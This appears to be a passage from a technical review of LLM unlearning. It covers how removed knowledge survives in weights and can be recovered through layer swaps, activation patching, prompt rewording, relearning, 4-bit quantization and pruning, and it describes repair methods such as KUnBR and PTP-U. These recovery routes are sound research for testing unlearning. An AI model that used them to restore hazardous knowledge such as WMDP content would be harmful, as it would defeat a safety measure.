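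Copied weights can even supply knowledge to a model that never had it. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, which processes both images and text, on profiles of individual people. They then copied the fine-tuned MLPs or attention parts into the pre-trained model, starting at the first layer and adding one layer at a time. The score was the gain in log-probability of the correct answers:

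gain = log p(answer; hybrid) − log p(answer; pre-trained model)

Copying only the MLPs produced 79 percent of the gain from copying both MLPs and attention, and copying only attention produced 58 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 because the effects overlap. Layers 8 to 15 contributed the largest gains. The pre-trained model stands in for a perfectly erased one, so this result corresponds to restoring the retrieval layer in the toy model. Some of the gain may reflect the wording of the answers, which fine-tuning also teaches, so the 79 percent can't be attributed to facts alone.

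These experiments added knowledge by fine-tuning, whereas a repair deals with knowledge that unlearning removed. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) restores a parameter after suppression, but in a very small network. Some of the network's units output zero until their input passes a threshold. Training had hidden one feature from the output by moving its threshold, and restoring a single saved bias partly exposed the feature again. When training could also change the network's internal representation, the same restoration had little effect. Both cases from the neuron example therefore occur in a trained network, though the paper doesn't extend this finding to large language models.

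### How much of the answer survives in the hidden state

Replacing the later layers can release suppressed knowledge only if the earlier layers still supply it. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) test for this in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They patch in the opposite direction from Hong and colleagues, inserting the unlearned model's hidden state after layer ℓ into the original model, whose remaining layers finish the computation. This is close to a hybrid in which every layer after ℓ is original.

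They repeat the test with a retrained reference as the source. Let Δ_ref(ℓ) be the drop in the answer's average log-probability per token when the hidden state comes from the reference, and Δ_u(ℓ) the drop when it comes from the unlearned model. The share of the answer that unlearning has removed at layer ℓ is

r(ℓ) = Δ_u(ℓ) / Δ_ref(ℓ), limited to the range from 0 to 1

The Unlearning Depth Score averages r(ℓ) over layers, giving more weight to layers with a larger Δ_ref and excluding those where Δ_ref is 0.05 or less. A score of 0 means the original layers can still read out everything, and a score of 1 means they can read out no more from the unlearned model than from the reference.

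In one example, a 16-layer model had learned to say "I don't know" instead of naming an author's genre, historical fiction. The log-probability of the genre fell by 1.299 with the reference's hidden state after layer 13, but by only 0.299 with the unlearned model's, so r is 0.23. The original's last two layers could therefore still produce most of the answer from the unlearned model's state. However, the drop was also small, 0.436, with the unlearned model's own final hidden state. The test supplies the correct beginning of the answer, which bypasses the refusal, so much of the knowledge was already accessible without a swap.

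Lee and colleagues computed the score for 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B that were meant to forget 10 percent of the TOFU authors. For each method, the table shows the version with the best balance of forgetting, privacy and utility on other measures.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Imitate its earlier output with the correct token's score lowered | 0.871 |
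| AltPO | Prefer an invented alternative answer | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | Make the old answer unlikely, adjusting for its length | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the old answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Move hidden states towards a random vector | 0.667 |
| NPO | Make the old answer unlikely | 0.619 |
| Gradient difference | Raise the loss on the old answer | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Write "I don't know" | 0.251 |

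A threshold of 0.77 best separated models trained on the forget set from models that were not, and only UNDIAL and AltPO passed it. The results partly support Hong and colleagues, because most methods left knowledge that the original layers could recover. But the amount varied too much to support the general conclusion that unlearning only hides knowledge. Scores also varied by question type. One IdkNLL model scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on names, titles and descriptions.

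The score is a useful preview of a swap that restores all the later layers, and computing it took about three minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model. Without a retrained reference, a developer can compare models using Δ_u alone, which gave almost the same ranking. The score probably overstates leakage because the test replaces hidden states only at the positions that predict the answer. The later layers can therefore still use the original model's processing of the question, which they couldn't do in a real hybrid.

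A high score doesn't show that restoring early layers is safe. The method copies no weights from the original model's early layers, so it can't detect the danger that Ko and colleagues' experiment demonstrates. With RMU, for example, the later layers can't use the random hidden state, so the method counts the knowledge as erased, but restoring the three layers that RMU changed brings all of it back.

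### Recovery without the original model's knowledge

The most convincing evidence of suppression comes from interventions that can't supply the missing facts. Xiang and colleagues trained an extra model to forget different TOFU authors from those the tested model had unlearned, and recorded how the extra model's hidden states changed at each layer. They then subtracted this change from the tested model's hidden states over three neighbouring layers. The correction contained none of the missing facts, but it recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90 percent in Gemma-2-9B. Random vectors of the same size recovered much less.

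These percentages are upper estimates, because the researchers tuned the strength of the correction on the forget questions, and the forget set contained only two authors. Still, the result suggests that part of the suppression is a shift in the hidden state that is common to many facts. If a layer produces that shift, replacing the layer could bring back facts that were never in the donor, as happened with the output layer in the toy model.

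Changing the prompt can also bring removed knowledge back. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, identified the words that had most influenced the original model's correct answer to each question, then added an instruction to focus on some of them. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered 51 percent of the forgotten answers about BBC news and 31 percent of those about Harry Potter. The procedure tried several word combinations for each question, so some successes may be luck. Still, it left the weights unchanged, and most of the keywords came from the question itself.

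This agrees with Hong and colleagues' view that unlearning often disrupts retrieval, but it doesn't confirm that the last layers are responsible. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports that training only the last two layers produced poor unlearning, even though their gradients were large. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes suppression to "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to keep the target knowledge out of the output. Restoring these neurons' original weights would remove the suppression, wherever they are in the model.

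### The experiment that would settle it

Hong and colleagues' experiment needs versions that copy weights. TOFU would be a better test than Harry Potter, because researchers can afford to train a reference without the forgotten authors. Starting from the same unlearned model, they would change the last three layers in four ways:

1. Insert the original model's coefficients, as Hong and colleagues did.
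2. Copy only W_K from the original model.
3. Copy the complete layers from the original model.
4. Copy the complete layers from the retrained reference.

They would have each version write full answers, then count the correct answers to forget questions and the broken answers to harmless ones. They would also insert the original model's coefficients into the retrained reference to see how many answers transfer with them.

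If copying W_K returned as many forgotten answers as inserting the coefficients, the weights in those layers would be suppressing the answers, and a repair would have to leave those weights unchanged. If only inserting the coefficients returned the answers, earlier layers would be passing altered inputs to those layers. If complete layers from the original model returned answers and complete layers from the reference model didn't, the original model's layers would be supplying at least part of the knowledge.

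A repair would work best if the original late layers received altered inputs on forget prompts and nearly normal inputs on harmless ones. They could then restore fluent text without restoring the removed answers.

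## Repairing the model while holding forgetting fixed

A plain layer swap can bring back forgotten material along with fluency, and the developer has to test the finished hybrid to find out how much has returned. Two methods from 2026 use the original model with tighter control over forgetting. KUnBR puts unlearned layers into the original model and trains them further there, so those layers must suppress the forgotten material without help from the rest of the unlearned model. PTP-U trains an unlearned model to behave like the original again on harmless text, but undoes any training step that breaks a fixed limit on forgetting. Neither method leaves copied original layers in the finished model, so both are only indirect evidence about layer swaps.

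### Cover layers

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* introduces KUnBR (knowledge density-guided unlearning via blocks re-insertion). The method is based on the hypothesis that ordinary unlearning works through a few "cover layers", which filter the forgotten material out of the output while other layers still hold it. This hypothesis rests on a finding by Hong and colleagues but goes beyond it, because inserting activations, as they did, doesn't show which layers' weights do the filtering.

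Cover layers might also stop further training from reaching the knowledge. Suppose a secret token's score is g × r, where an early layer supplies r = 6 and a late layer supplies g = 1. Training can lower the score through either layer. If it lowers g to 0.1, the score drops to 0.6. The gradient that reaches the early layer is proportional to g, so it also drops to a tenth, and r stays near 6. Putting the original late layer back returns g to 1 and restores the gradient to its full size.

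This explanation works only if the late layer shrinks the signal. A late layer that subtracted 5 from the score would hide the secret just as well without weakening the gradient. The paper's evidence for the obstruction is that re-insertion improves its results, but other explanations could also account for the improvement.

### How KUnBR retrains a block

The method has five steps:

1. Unlearn briefly with gradient difference, changing all layers. This is the warm-up.
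2. Compute the knowledge density of each layer ℓ, K(ℓ) = mean over F of ‖∇L(ℓ)‖₁. Here L is the ordinary prediction loss, the gradient is with respect to the layer's weights, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Dividing by the total over all layers turns the densities into shares.
3. Group neighbouring layers into blocks of equal size and add up their shares. The default is eight blocks, which gives blocks of four layers in a 32-layer model.
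4. Select the blocks with the highest density, six by default, but leave out any block that contains one of the last two layers.
5. Insert the selected blocks into the original model, freeze all its other layers, and apply gradient difference again. Then return the retrained blocks to the unlearned model.

Knowledge density resembles the numerator of Ranjan and colleagues' score, Sig, but has no retain gradient in the denominator. A layer that affects all text can therefore score as high as one that holds the forgotten facts. For example, density rises sharply in the last two layers, which the paper attributes to their part in producing the output, not to stored knowledge. The default setting also limits the score's effect. With the last block excluded and six blocks selected, only one or two of the remaining seven are not retrained.

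The paper describes the retraining as independent for each block. If KUnBR treats one block at a time, the model in step 5 is a hybrid with m = 0 in that block and m = 1 everywhere else. KUnBR trains this hybrid not to give the forgotten answers, even though original layers surround the block. Ordinary unlearning trains all layers together, so each can depend on the others to suppress an answer. Forgetting might therefore survive a later layer swap better with KUnBR, because restoring the original layers outside one retrained block would recreate a model already trained not to give those answers. Nobody appears to have tested this. The training objective also doesn't prevent a block from becoming a new cover layer, since suppressing the answer inside the block satisfies the objective too.

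### What KUnBR keeps out after relearning

The main test comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They fine-tune an unlearned model on four fifths of the forgotten facts and test it on the remaining fifth. The facts are nearly independent, so training on some should not teach the model the others. When the model had learned the facts in pretraining, this fine-tuning recovered at least 88 percent of the original accuracy for every unlearning method they tried.

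*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* applies the same test to Llama-3-8B. Each table cell gives percent accuracy before and after relearning, and guessing would give about 25%. The "Years" questions are about when 20th-century events happened. The birthdays belong to invented people the model first had to learn about. Part of MMLU serves as a forget set here.

| Model | WMDP | Years | MMLU | Birthdays |
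|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 65.6 | 63.2 | 54.7 | 99.3 |
| Gradient difference | 30.5 → 62.4 | 25.9 → 68.3 | 35.0 → 57.6 | 64.9 → 80.2 |
| RMU | 29.9 → 64.9 | 24.2 → 68.3 | 24.8 → 49.0 | 36.3 → 88.5 |
| NPO | 35.6 → 58.4 | 26.5 → 67.7 | 31.2 → 38.8 | 71.3 → 78.3 |
| KUnBR | 29.2 → 38.8 | 25.9 → 36.0 | 16.5 → 28.0 | 36.9 → 43.9 |

On WMDP, gradient difference and KUnBR look almost equally good before relearning. After relearning, the gradient difference model has regained 92 percent of the original model's margin over guessing, and the KUnBR model has regained 34 percent. Each fifth of Deeb and Roger's data has only 157 questions, so a gap of less than about ten points in accuracy may be chance, but the gap here is 24 points.

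KUnBR does not outperform the other methods on every test. On MMLU, accuracy rose by 11.5 points after KUnBR and by only 7.6 after NPO, although KUnBR still ended lower. On birthdays with Zephyr-7B, KUnBR had the largest rise of any method, from 26.8 to 47.1 percent, and gradient difference ended slightly lower, at 46.5. But the size of the rise can be misleading. NPO's birthday accuracy on Llama rose by only 7 points because NPO had removed so little knowledge to begin with. The KUnBR model's 16.5 percent on MMLU is also below chance, so the model may retain the correct answers but have been trained not to choose them.

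It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from re-insertion. The paper treats KUnBR without re-insertion as plain gradient difference and gives the same figures for both. But KUnBR ran with a weight of 0.1 on the retain loss, whereas the gradient difference baseline used 1, so some of the improvement may come from the lower weight.

The test without the warm-up also fits poorly with the cover-layer hypothesis. Without a warm-up, the model has no cover layers, so retraining blocks inside the original should work just as well. It did on Years, where accuracy was 36.7 percent after relearning, but not on WMDP, where accuracy went back up to 56.6 percent.

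Results also differ widely between similar settings. With four blocks, accuracy on Years after relearning was 25.9 percent when KUnBR retrained a quarter of the blocks, 45.6 percent with half, and 25.9 percent with three quarters. Nothing in the method would explain this pattern, so results may vary widely between runs.

The fluency results look good but are weak evidence that the text is fluent. After unlearning WMDP, KUnBR scored 703.1, above gradient difference (678.9) and RMU (609.8) but below gradient ascent (707.8). The score measures n-gram entropy, which can be as high for varied nonsense as for good prose, and the comparison omits the original model's score. In the Years test, KUnBR's fluency and its three other utility scores are identical to RMU's, probably because of a copying error.

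In a more informative printed example, the models were asked when an invented woman named Julia Brown was born. The KUnBR model gave a wrong year in a complete sentence, both before and after relearning, while the RMU model's output was unusable. One example can't show that the text is fluent in general. KUnBR provides better evidence about making forgetting last than about repairing text.

### A limit for every forgotten fact

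Chen and colleagues asked which of the changes made by unlearning are still needed once a model has forgotten enough. They took checkpoints from several unlearning methods, fine-tuned a copy of each towards the original model while trying to keep the forgetting, and compared the copies with the untouched checkpoints. On retained text, the copies' hidden states generally moved closer to the original's, while forgetting stayed about the same. The gain in utility varied between methods. They call changes that can be reversed in this way "recoverable drift".

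Their own method, Propose-Then-Project Unlearning (PTP-U), first edits the original model until it has forgotten enough, then repairs it. Both stages use the same definition of "enough". For each forgotten fact u,

S_u(θ) = mean of [ℓ(a | q) − ℓ(a | q̄)]

where q is a question about the fact, q̄ is a matched question that does not ask about it, a is the answer, and ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token. The mean covers several wordings of the question and the answer. The limit is

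S_u(θ) ≤ S_u(θ0) − log 2

and it has to hold for every fact separately, so good forgetting of one fact can't make up for a leak of another.

Suppose the tokens of an answer have a typical probability of 0.8 after the real question and 0.1 after the control question. Then S is log 8 and the limit is log 4, which the model meets if the 0.8 drops to 0.4. Making all text worse would lower both probabilities and leave their ratio about the same, so producing gibberish would not help a repaired model meet the limit.

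The limit is mild for short answers, though. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.4 could still be the model's first choice. For a ten-token answer, halving every token's probability makes the answer 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less likely. A model could also satisfy the limit by making the answer more likely after the control question. Even so, accuracy in the experiments fell almost to the level of guessing.

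Within these limits, PTP-U minimises drift on harmless text:

D(θ) = mean over s of Σ p0(t | s) log [p0(t | s) / pθ(t | s)]

Here s is a stretch of harmless text, t runs over all possible next tokens, and p0 and pθ are the probabilities from the original and edited models. D is zero if both models make identical predictions. If the original gives "the" a probability of 0.9 and "at" 0.1, and the edited model swaps these probabilities, that position contributes 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9, or about 1.76.

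### The analytic edit

PTP-U's first stage changes three neighbouring layers, the last of them layer 23. It considers only a few directions in which their weights could move, and estimates how each direction affects drift and S. It then solves a small problem with a known formula:

minimise gᵀz + ½ zᵀHz subject to Jz ≤ −r

The vector z gives the distance to move along each direction. The gradient g and the matrix H approximate the resulting change in drift, and J approximates the change in S. The remaining reduction needed in S is r. To avoid large jumps, PTP-U targets a reduction in S of at most 0.25 per step.

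For the first step, g is zero because the original model has no drift. In an example with one fact and two directions that reduce S equally well, J = (1, 1). If drift grows four times as fast along the second direction, H has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. With r = 0.25, the solution is z = (−0.20, −0.05), so the edit moves four times as far in the direction that causes less drift. Since log 2 is about 0.69, reaching the limit would take three such steps if the approximations were exact.

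The predictions are not exact, so PTP-U checks every step on the real model. If a step's effect differs too much from the prediction, or the step breaks a limit already met, PTP-U rejects it and tries a smaller one. Within each layer, it edits attention first and then recalculates the MLP edit, because the attention edit changes the MLP's inputs. Compared with an MLP edit based on the old inputs, this lowered WMDP accuracy from 32.13 to 28.99 percent and raised MMLU accuracy from 61.76 to 63.80 percent, with the same recovery stage afterwards. Layers in a hybrid can also fail together because changing one layer changes the inputs to later ones.

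### Recovery that can be refused

The second stage fine-tunes the edited model on harmless text. Its target lies between the current model's probabilities and the original's:

q = (1 − α) p_current + α p0

The starting value of α is 0.5, so if the current model gives "the" a probability of 0.1 and the original gives it 0.9, the target is 0.5. An adjustable penalty increases the pressure to forget when the model exceeds a limit. After each round, PTP-U keeps the new weights only if the model is still within every limit and drift has fallen. Otherwise, it returns to the previous weights and takes a smaller step.

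Other methods also put one of the two aims into a constraint. *SAUL* (2026) stops training the model to forget once it meets the forgetting limit, but continues training on the retain set. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) instead limits the retention loss and minimises a forgetting loss. A limit on forgetting fits better when repairing a model that has already forgotten enough, because the only remaining task is to reduce the damage.

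Chen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time in an ablation to show what the limits contribute. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with WMDP averaged over its biology and cybersecurity parts.

| Version | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.05 | 68.37 |
| Analytic edit without recovery | 29.23 | 57.92 |
| Edit and recovery within the limits | 28.99 | 63.80 |
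| Edit and recovery without the limits | 44.62 | 64.84 |
| Recovery stage without the analytic edit | 34.31 | 60.26 |
| Recovery straight towards the original (α = 1) | 29.81 | 60.72 |

The edit lowered MMLU accuracy by 10.45 points. Recovery within the limits restored 5.88 of those points (56 percent) and hardly changed WMDP accuracy. Recovery without the limits gained another 1.04 MMLU points, barely more than the reported uncertainty of either score, so holding forgetting fixed sacrificed almost no utility in this experiment. Removing the limits also let WMDP accuracy rise by 15.63 points, about halfway back to the original model's level.

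Without the limits, many correct answers came back, probably in large part because the analytic edit had suppressed the hazardous knowledge and retraining exposed it again. This stage trained only on harmless text, so it should not have taught the model hazardous facts. Some of the rise may reflect a general improvement in answering exam questions, but MMLU accuracy rose by only 7 points. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the same risk, which a retrained reference ideally would not have.

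The model repaired within the limits may also retain suppressed knowledge. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models for another 32 steps on harmless data. PTP-U kept 70.23 percent of its forgetting quality, RMU 62.33 percent and attention smoothing 17.17 percent. PTP-U without the limits kept 48.42 percent, but that version had probably recovered some of the knowledge before the test began, so the difference between the two PTP-U versions doesn't measure only resistance to relearning.

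The evidence for fluent text is thinner. The ablation uses MMLU, which doesn't test fluency, but Chen and colleagues did have GPT-4o rate the fluency of finished models. After facts about famous people were removed, PTP-U scored 3.93, close to the original model's 4.20 and well above NPO's 3.30. After the Harry Potter books were removed from Llama-2-7B, PTP-U scored 3.34, compared with 4.03 for the original and 3.28 for attention smoothing. These ratings don't separate the effect of recovery from the effect of a careful edit.

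Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their local approximations do not guarantee the smallest possible drift, and that the limits cover only a sample of questions, so the model might still retrieve a forgotten fact by a route the sample does not test. On questions about famous people, attention smoothing leaked less than PTP-U when the prompts were direct (10.62 against 13.08 percent overlap with the correct answers) but more when they were adversarial (26.80 against 15.20 percent).

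### Merging two unlearned models

Another way to reduce damage is to combine models that have each undergone unlearning. In their competition entry, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two LoRA adapters on the same 7-billion-parameter model with different settings. One adapter forgot too much and the other too little. They merged the two with TIES, which discards the smallest changes, selects one direction (up or down) for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. If one adapter changes a weight by +0.03 and the other by −0.01, a plain average is +0.01, but TIES keeps +0.03.

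Xu and colleagues used a membership inference attack to measure the balance between forgetting too little and forgetting too much. A score of 0.5 means the attack can't distinguish forgotten text from unseen text. A score near 1 means it still identifies the forgotten text as training data, and a score near 0 means the forgotten text has abnormally high loss. The two parent models scored 0.022 and 0.818, and the merged model scored 0.501. In the same local test, the merged model's overall competition score was 0.806, compared with 0.481 and 0.504 for the parents. A plain average of the two adapters had an overall score of only 0.244, worse than either parent, so averaging models that share an ancestor doesn't necessarily work well.

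On the organisers' hidden data, the merged model came second with an overall score of 0.487, but its privacy score was 0.048 out of 1. The organisers, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), interpret this in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* as a sign that some of the information remained in the weights. The privacy score is 1 − 2|AUC − 0.5|, where AUC is the attack result, so 0.048 could come from an AUC of 0.976 or 0.024. An AUC of 0.024 would mean excessive forgetting, which seems at least as likely because the local model that forgot too much had nearly the same privacy score, 0.045, and similar results on the forgetting and retention tasks.

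Merging did not repair the text. When asked for an email address, the merged model repeated the digit 6 endlessly, and it did the same when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Its score on 50 common-knowledge questions fell from 0.88 to 0.35, while its MMLU accuracy stayed at 48 percent. Both parent models had learned to lower the probability of old answers, and averaging them did not give the merged model better ones.

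In *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use merging to handle a series of deletion requests in models that process images and text. They train one adapter per request and merge them all. When they left out a request's own adapter, the merged model still partly forgot the material in that request. The edits therefore overlap, much like the common shift in hidden states that Xiang and colleagues found. The overlap can reinforce forgetting, but adapters can cancel each other or damage retained knowledge, so Wang and colleagues adjust the conflicting directions before merging. After 100 requests, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 24.4 percent of image questions about forgotten material, compared with 65.8 percent without unlearning. For retained material, the figures were 60.6 and 67.2 percent.

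### Putting a limit on a plain swap

The methods require different data and computing time. The costs come from different hardware and tasks, so they show only the rough scale.

| Method | Needs, besides the original model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain swap | An unlearned model and a test for choosing layers | No training; about half an hour of search on one A100 |
| KUnBR | Forget set and retain set | 17 minutes on one A800 |
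| PTP-U | Questions about each fact, matched control questions and harmless text | 35.5 minutes and 42.7 GB of memory |
| Merging with TIES | Two unlearning runs from the same original | Two A100s; no time given |

The figure for the plain swap comes from the Selective Layer Restoration search by Zhang and colleagues, which has no limit on forgetting. A search with such a limit would take longer. KUnBR took slightly less than the 20 minutes that gradient difference took on the same task. In PTP-U, the analytic edit takes 31.8 minutes and recovery takes only 3.7, so recovery would add little time for a developer who already has an unlearned model. The developer would first have to check that the model meets the limits, because PTP-U's recovery starts from a model that already meets them.

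A developer could also use PTP-U's acceptance rule to control a swap. Starting from the unlearned model, the developer would move one layer towards its original weights, then compute S for every forgotten fact and D on harmless text. The developer would keep the change only if every fact stayed within its limit and the drift, D, fell. In a hypothetical example, restoring layer 6 completely lowers D from 0.9 to 0.5 but breaks the limit for 3 of 200 facts. Restoring it halfway, with m = 0.5, lowers D to 0.7 and breaks no limits, so the developer keeps that version and moves on to another layer.

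These checks measure the probabilities the model assigns to fixed texts, so they are much faster than generating and judging long answers. Because each check runs on the mixture of layers built so far, it can also detect when two layers that are safe to restore separately reveal forgotten material when restored together. No published experiment appears to have tested this approach, and the final model's written answers would still need testing.

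Even with such a rule, a swap is less flexible than fine-tuning. In the earlier calculation, an edit to the last block lowered the score of an address's first token from 8 to 2 and the score of "the" from 5 to 1, while "at" stayed at 4. If the scores change in proportion to m, restoring the block halfway raises the address token to 5 and "the" to 3. The address token would then be the most likely again, with a probability of 67 percent, and the secret would leak. The harmless prompt would remain unrepaired, because "at" would still score higher than "the", 4 to 3. Fine-tuning could raise "the" back to 5 on both prompts and leave the address token at 2, because it can find weights that neither the original nor the unlearned model has.

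## Testing a repaired model for residual knowledge and traces of editing

Repairing a model can expose knowledge that its broken text had hidden, so the developer has to repeat every test for remaining knowledge, including those the unlearned model passed before the repair. The evidence on what each test can detect comes from unlearned models without restored layers.

### Four models and six tests

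A leakage score needs something to compare it with. In one experiment on TOFU, a retrained reference gave the correct answers to forget questions an average probability of 0.104, although it had never seen them. The original model gave them 0.992. A developer can place the hybrid between these two values:

recovered share = (P_hybrid − P_reference) / (P_original − P_reference)

A share of 0 means the hybrid gives the answers no more probability than the reference does, and 1 means it matches the original. In the TOFU example, a hybrid with a probability of 0.28 would have a share of 0.20. The leak was there before the repair if the unlearned model also has a share of 0.20, but the swap caused it if the unlearned model's share is 0. An average can hide a few facts that have returned completely, so the developer should also calculate the share for each fact.

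The tests run roughly from cheap to expensive, and a hybrid that fails an early one doesn't need the rest.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and paraphrased questions | Answers the model gives readily | Answers that need another wording or language |
| Free generation | Memorised passages and rare leaks | Knowledge that no prompt happens to touch |
| Answer probabilities | Answers that are likely but not the model's first choice | Facts the model would express in other words |
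| Internal probes | Information in hidden states that doesn't reach the output | Information in a form the probe can't read |
| Compression | Suppression that depends on small weight changes | Knowledge behind larger changes |
| Relearning | Knowledge that brief training brings back | Knowledge that needs more or different training |

### Questions, free text and probabilities

The developer first asks all four models the original forget questions and then paraphrases of them, because unlearning may affect only the wording it trained on. Scoring the answers becomes harder once the text is fluent. MUSE uses ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "The author's full name is Elena Marsh", a damaged model that writes "at at at" scores 0. A repaired model that answers "The author's full name is Tomas Reed" hasn't leaked the name, but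 its answer shares five of the seven words and scores 0.71.

A keyword test avoids this problem. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* counts a leak only if the author's exact full name appears in the answer. This rule can miss leaks instead, because a name with one wrong letter counts as forgotten. A person should therefore read the near misses.

Free generation can reveal knowledge that the test questions don't cover. MUSE's verbatim test gives the model the beginning of a forgotten passage and uses ROUGE to compare its continuation with the real text. One sample per prompt is too few to detect rare leaks. If a model gives a forgotten address in 2 percent of its answers, a single sample will almost always miss it, while 128 samples have a 92 percent chance of including it. Repeated sampling matters for a hybrid because restored layers can make its answers more varied, as they did in Selective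 Layer Restoration.

For the third test, the developer supplies the correct answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it. This detects the answer even if it ranks second at every step. Only the tokens that carry the fact should count, because a model can predict the standard phrases around a fact without knowing the fact. Lee and colleagues do this in their Unlearning Depth Score for the same reason.

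Membership inference also works with probabilities, but its results are easy to misread. A common version, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the k percent of tokens in a passage that the model finds least likely:

score(x) = mean over i in I of log p(x_i | earlier tokens)

Here I is the set of those positions. A high score suggests that the passage was in the training data, because even its least likely tokens are fairly probable. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, show how this score can mislead. They applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, for 100 successive deletion requests at a high learning rate, and then fine-tuned it on the forget set. The AUC of the attack fell from 70.8 to 26.1 percent after the deletions and rose to 74.5 percent after the fine-tuning, as if the model had regained the text. But its accuracy on the forgotten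 text rose only from 0 to 2.1 percent, compared with 78.9 percent originally. They explain that probabilities can recover faster for forgotten text than for retained text, which makes the two sets distinguishable again even though the model is still broken.

### Looking inside the model

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while the model's weights stay frozen. If the probe can predict the birth city of an author the model was meant to forget, the hidden states contain information about that city. The probe itself also learns during this training, so the developer needs to compare its accuracy on the repaired model with its accuracy on the retrained reference.

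Patching experiments need a similar control because, as *TULIP* points out, a receiving model that already encodes a fact may complete it without using the patched state. A hybrid's original layers may encode the answer, so the retrained reference is a safer model to patch into.

Other measures, such as mean PCA distance, track how far the hidden states have moved. To compute it, Xu and colleagues find the two directions in which the original model's hidden states vary most at each layer and measure how far the average hidden state has moved along them. They then average this distance over all layers. The table gives the mean distance for Yi-6B after 100 unlearning requests with gradient ascent, along with percentage accuracy on the forgotten text.

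| Learning rate | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 9.6 | 16.8 | 80.8 |
| 0.000005 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| 0.00003 | 133.2 | 0.05 | 2.1 |

All three models had lost most of their accuracy, but the distance separated the two that could recover from the one that couldn't. No single threshold applies to every case, though. In another run, Yi-6B recovered almost fully from a distance of 31.7. A Llama-3-8B-Instruct model unlearned with NPO had a distance of only 1.3 but regained just 43.6 percent accuracy, compared with at least 77 percent after gentler runs.

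In a hybrid, the swap itself also affects the distance. If the restored layers are the model's first layers, their hidden states match the original's on every prompt. The developer should therefore calculate the distance separately for harmless prompts, where the hidden states should be close to the original's, and for forget prompts, where they should resemble the retrained reference's.

### What compression can bring back

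Quantization stores weights with fewer bits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. In its simplest form, it rounds each weight w to a multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

N is the number of bits, and the maximum is taken over a block of weights. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.8, the step Δ is 0.1. If unlearning changed a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the edit disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the rounded values differ. According to *QUAIL* (2026), rounding removes updates smaller than half a step. This is only a rule of thumb, because a change from 0.34 to 0.36 is just as small but moves the rounded value from 0.3 to 0.4.

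In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearned models before and after quantization. On MUSE, unlearning methods that also protected utility left an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge in place at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization. They attribute the increase to the small learning rates that unlearning uses to protect utility, which change the weights so little that rounding removes many of the changes. The peak rate in the MUSE experiments was 0.00001, a thirtieth of the rate used to train Llama-3-8B.

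A small replication applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TOFU. It added a second kind of compression, magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers to forget questions. The retrained reference scored 0.104 and the original model 0.992.

| Method | Unlearned | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
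|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

A gain in utility can hide the return of forgotten knowledge, as it did in the gradient difference model. Unlearning had reduced this model's utility to 0.465, compared with 0.648 for the reference. Pruning 20 percent of the weights raised utility to 0.637, so a developer who checked only this score would think the repair was almost complete. But pruning also raised the probability of the forgotten answers from 0.028 to 0.979, a recovered share of 0.99.

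Pruning cancels the unlearning edit to the smallest weights, much as a layer swap cancels the edit to the restored layers. If pruning sets a weight to zero in both the original and the unlearned model, the two models no longer differ at that weight. Either operation can raise both utility and leakage, because the edit lowered both.

The replication also found that, in the output matrices of the MLPs, 76 percent of the weights that gradient difference had changed most were among the smallest 10 percent, which pruning removes first. SimNPO had changed weights about twice as much as gradient difference, which fits its better resistance to 4-bit rounding. RMU's edits were much less concentrated in small weights, yet pruning 20 percent of weights still brought back the forgotten answers, so the location of the edits doesn't fully explain why pruning restores knowledge. The replication's details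 call for some caution because its write-up misstates the number of authors in TOFU as 450 instead of 200, but its 4-bit results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues.

Newer methods reduce the problem but do not solve it. Wang, Deng and colleagues found in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) that unlearned models kept about 13 percent of the original model's knowledge of forgotten MUSE news articles at full precision, and about 54 percent after 4-bit quantization. They suggest that forgetting lasts only while the weights stay close to their unlearned values, and that rounding moves them too far away.

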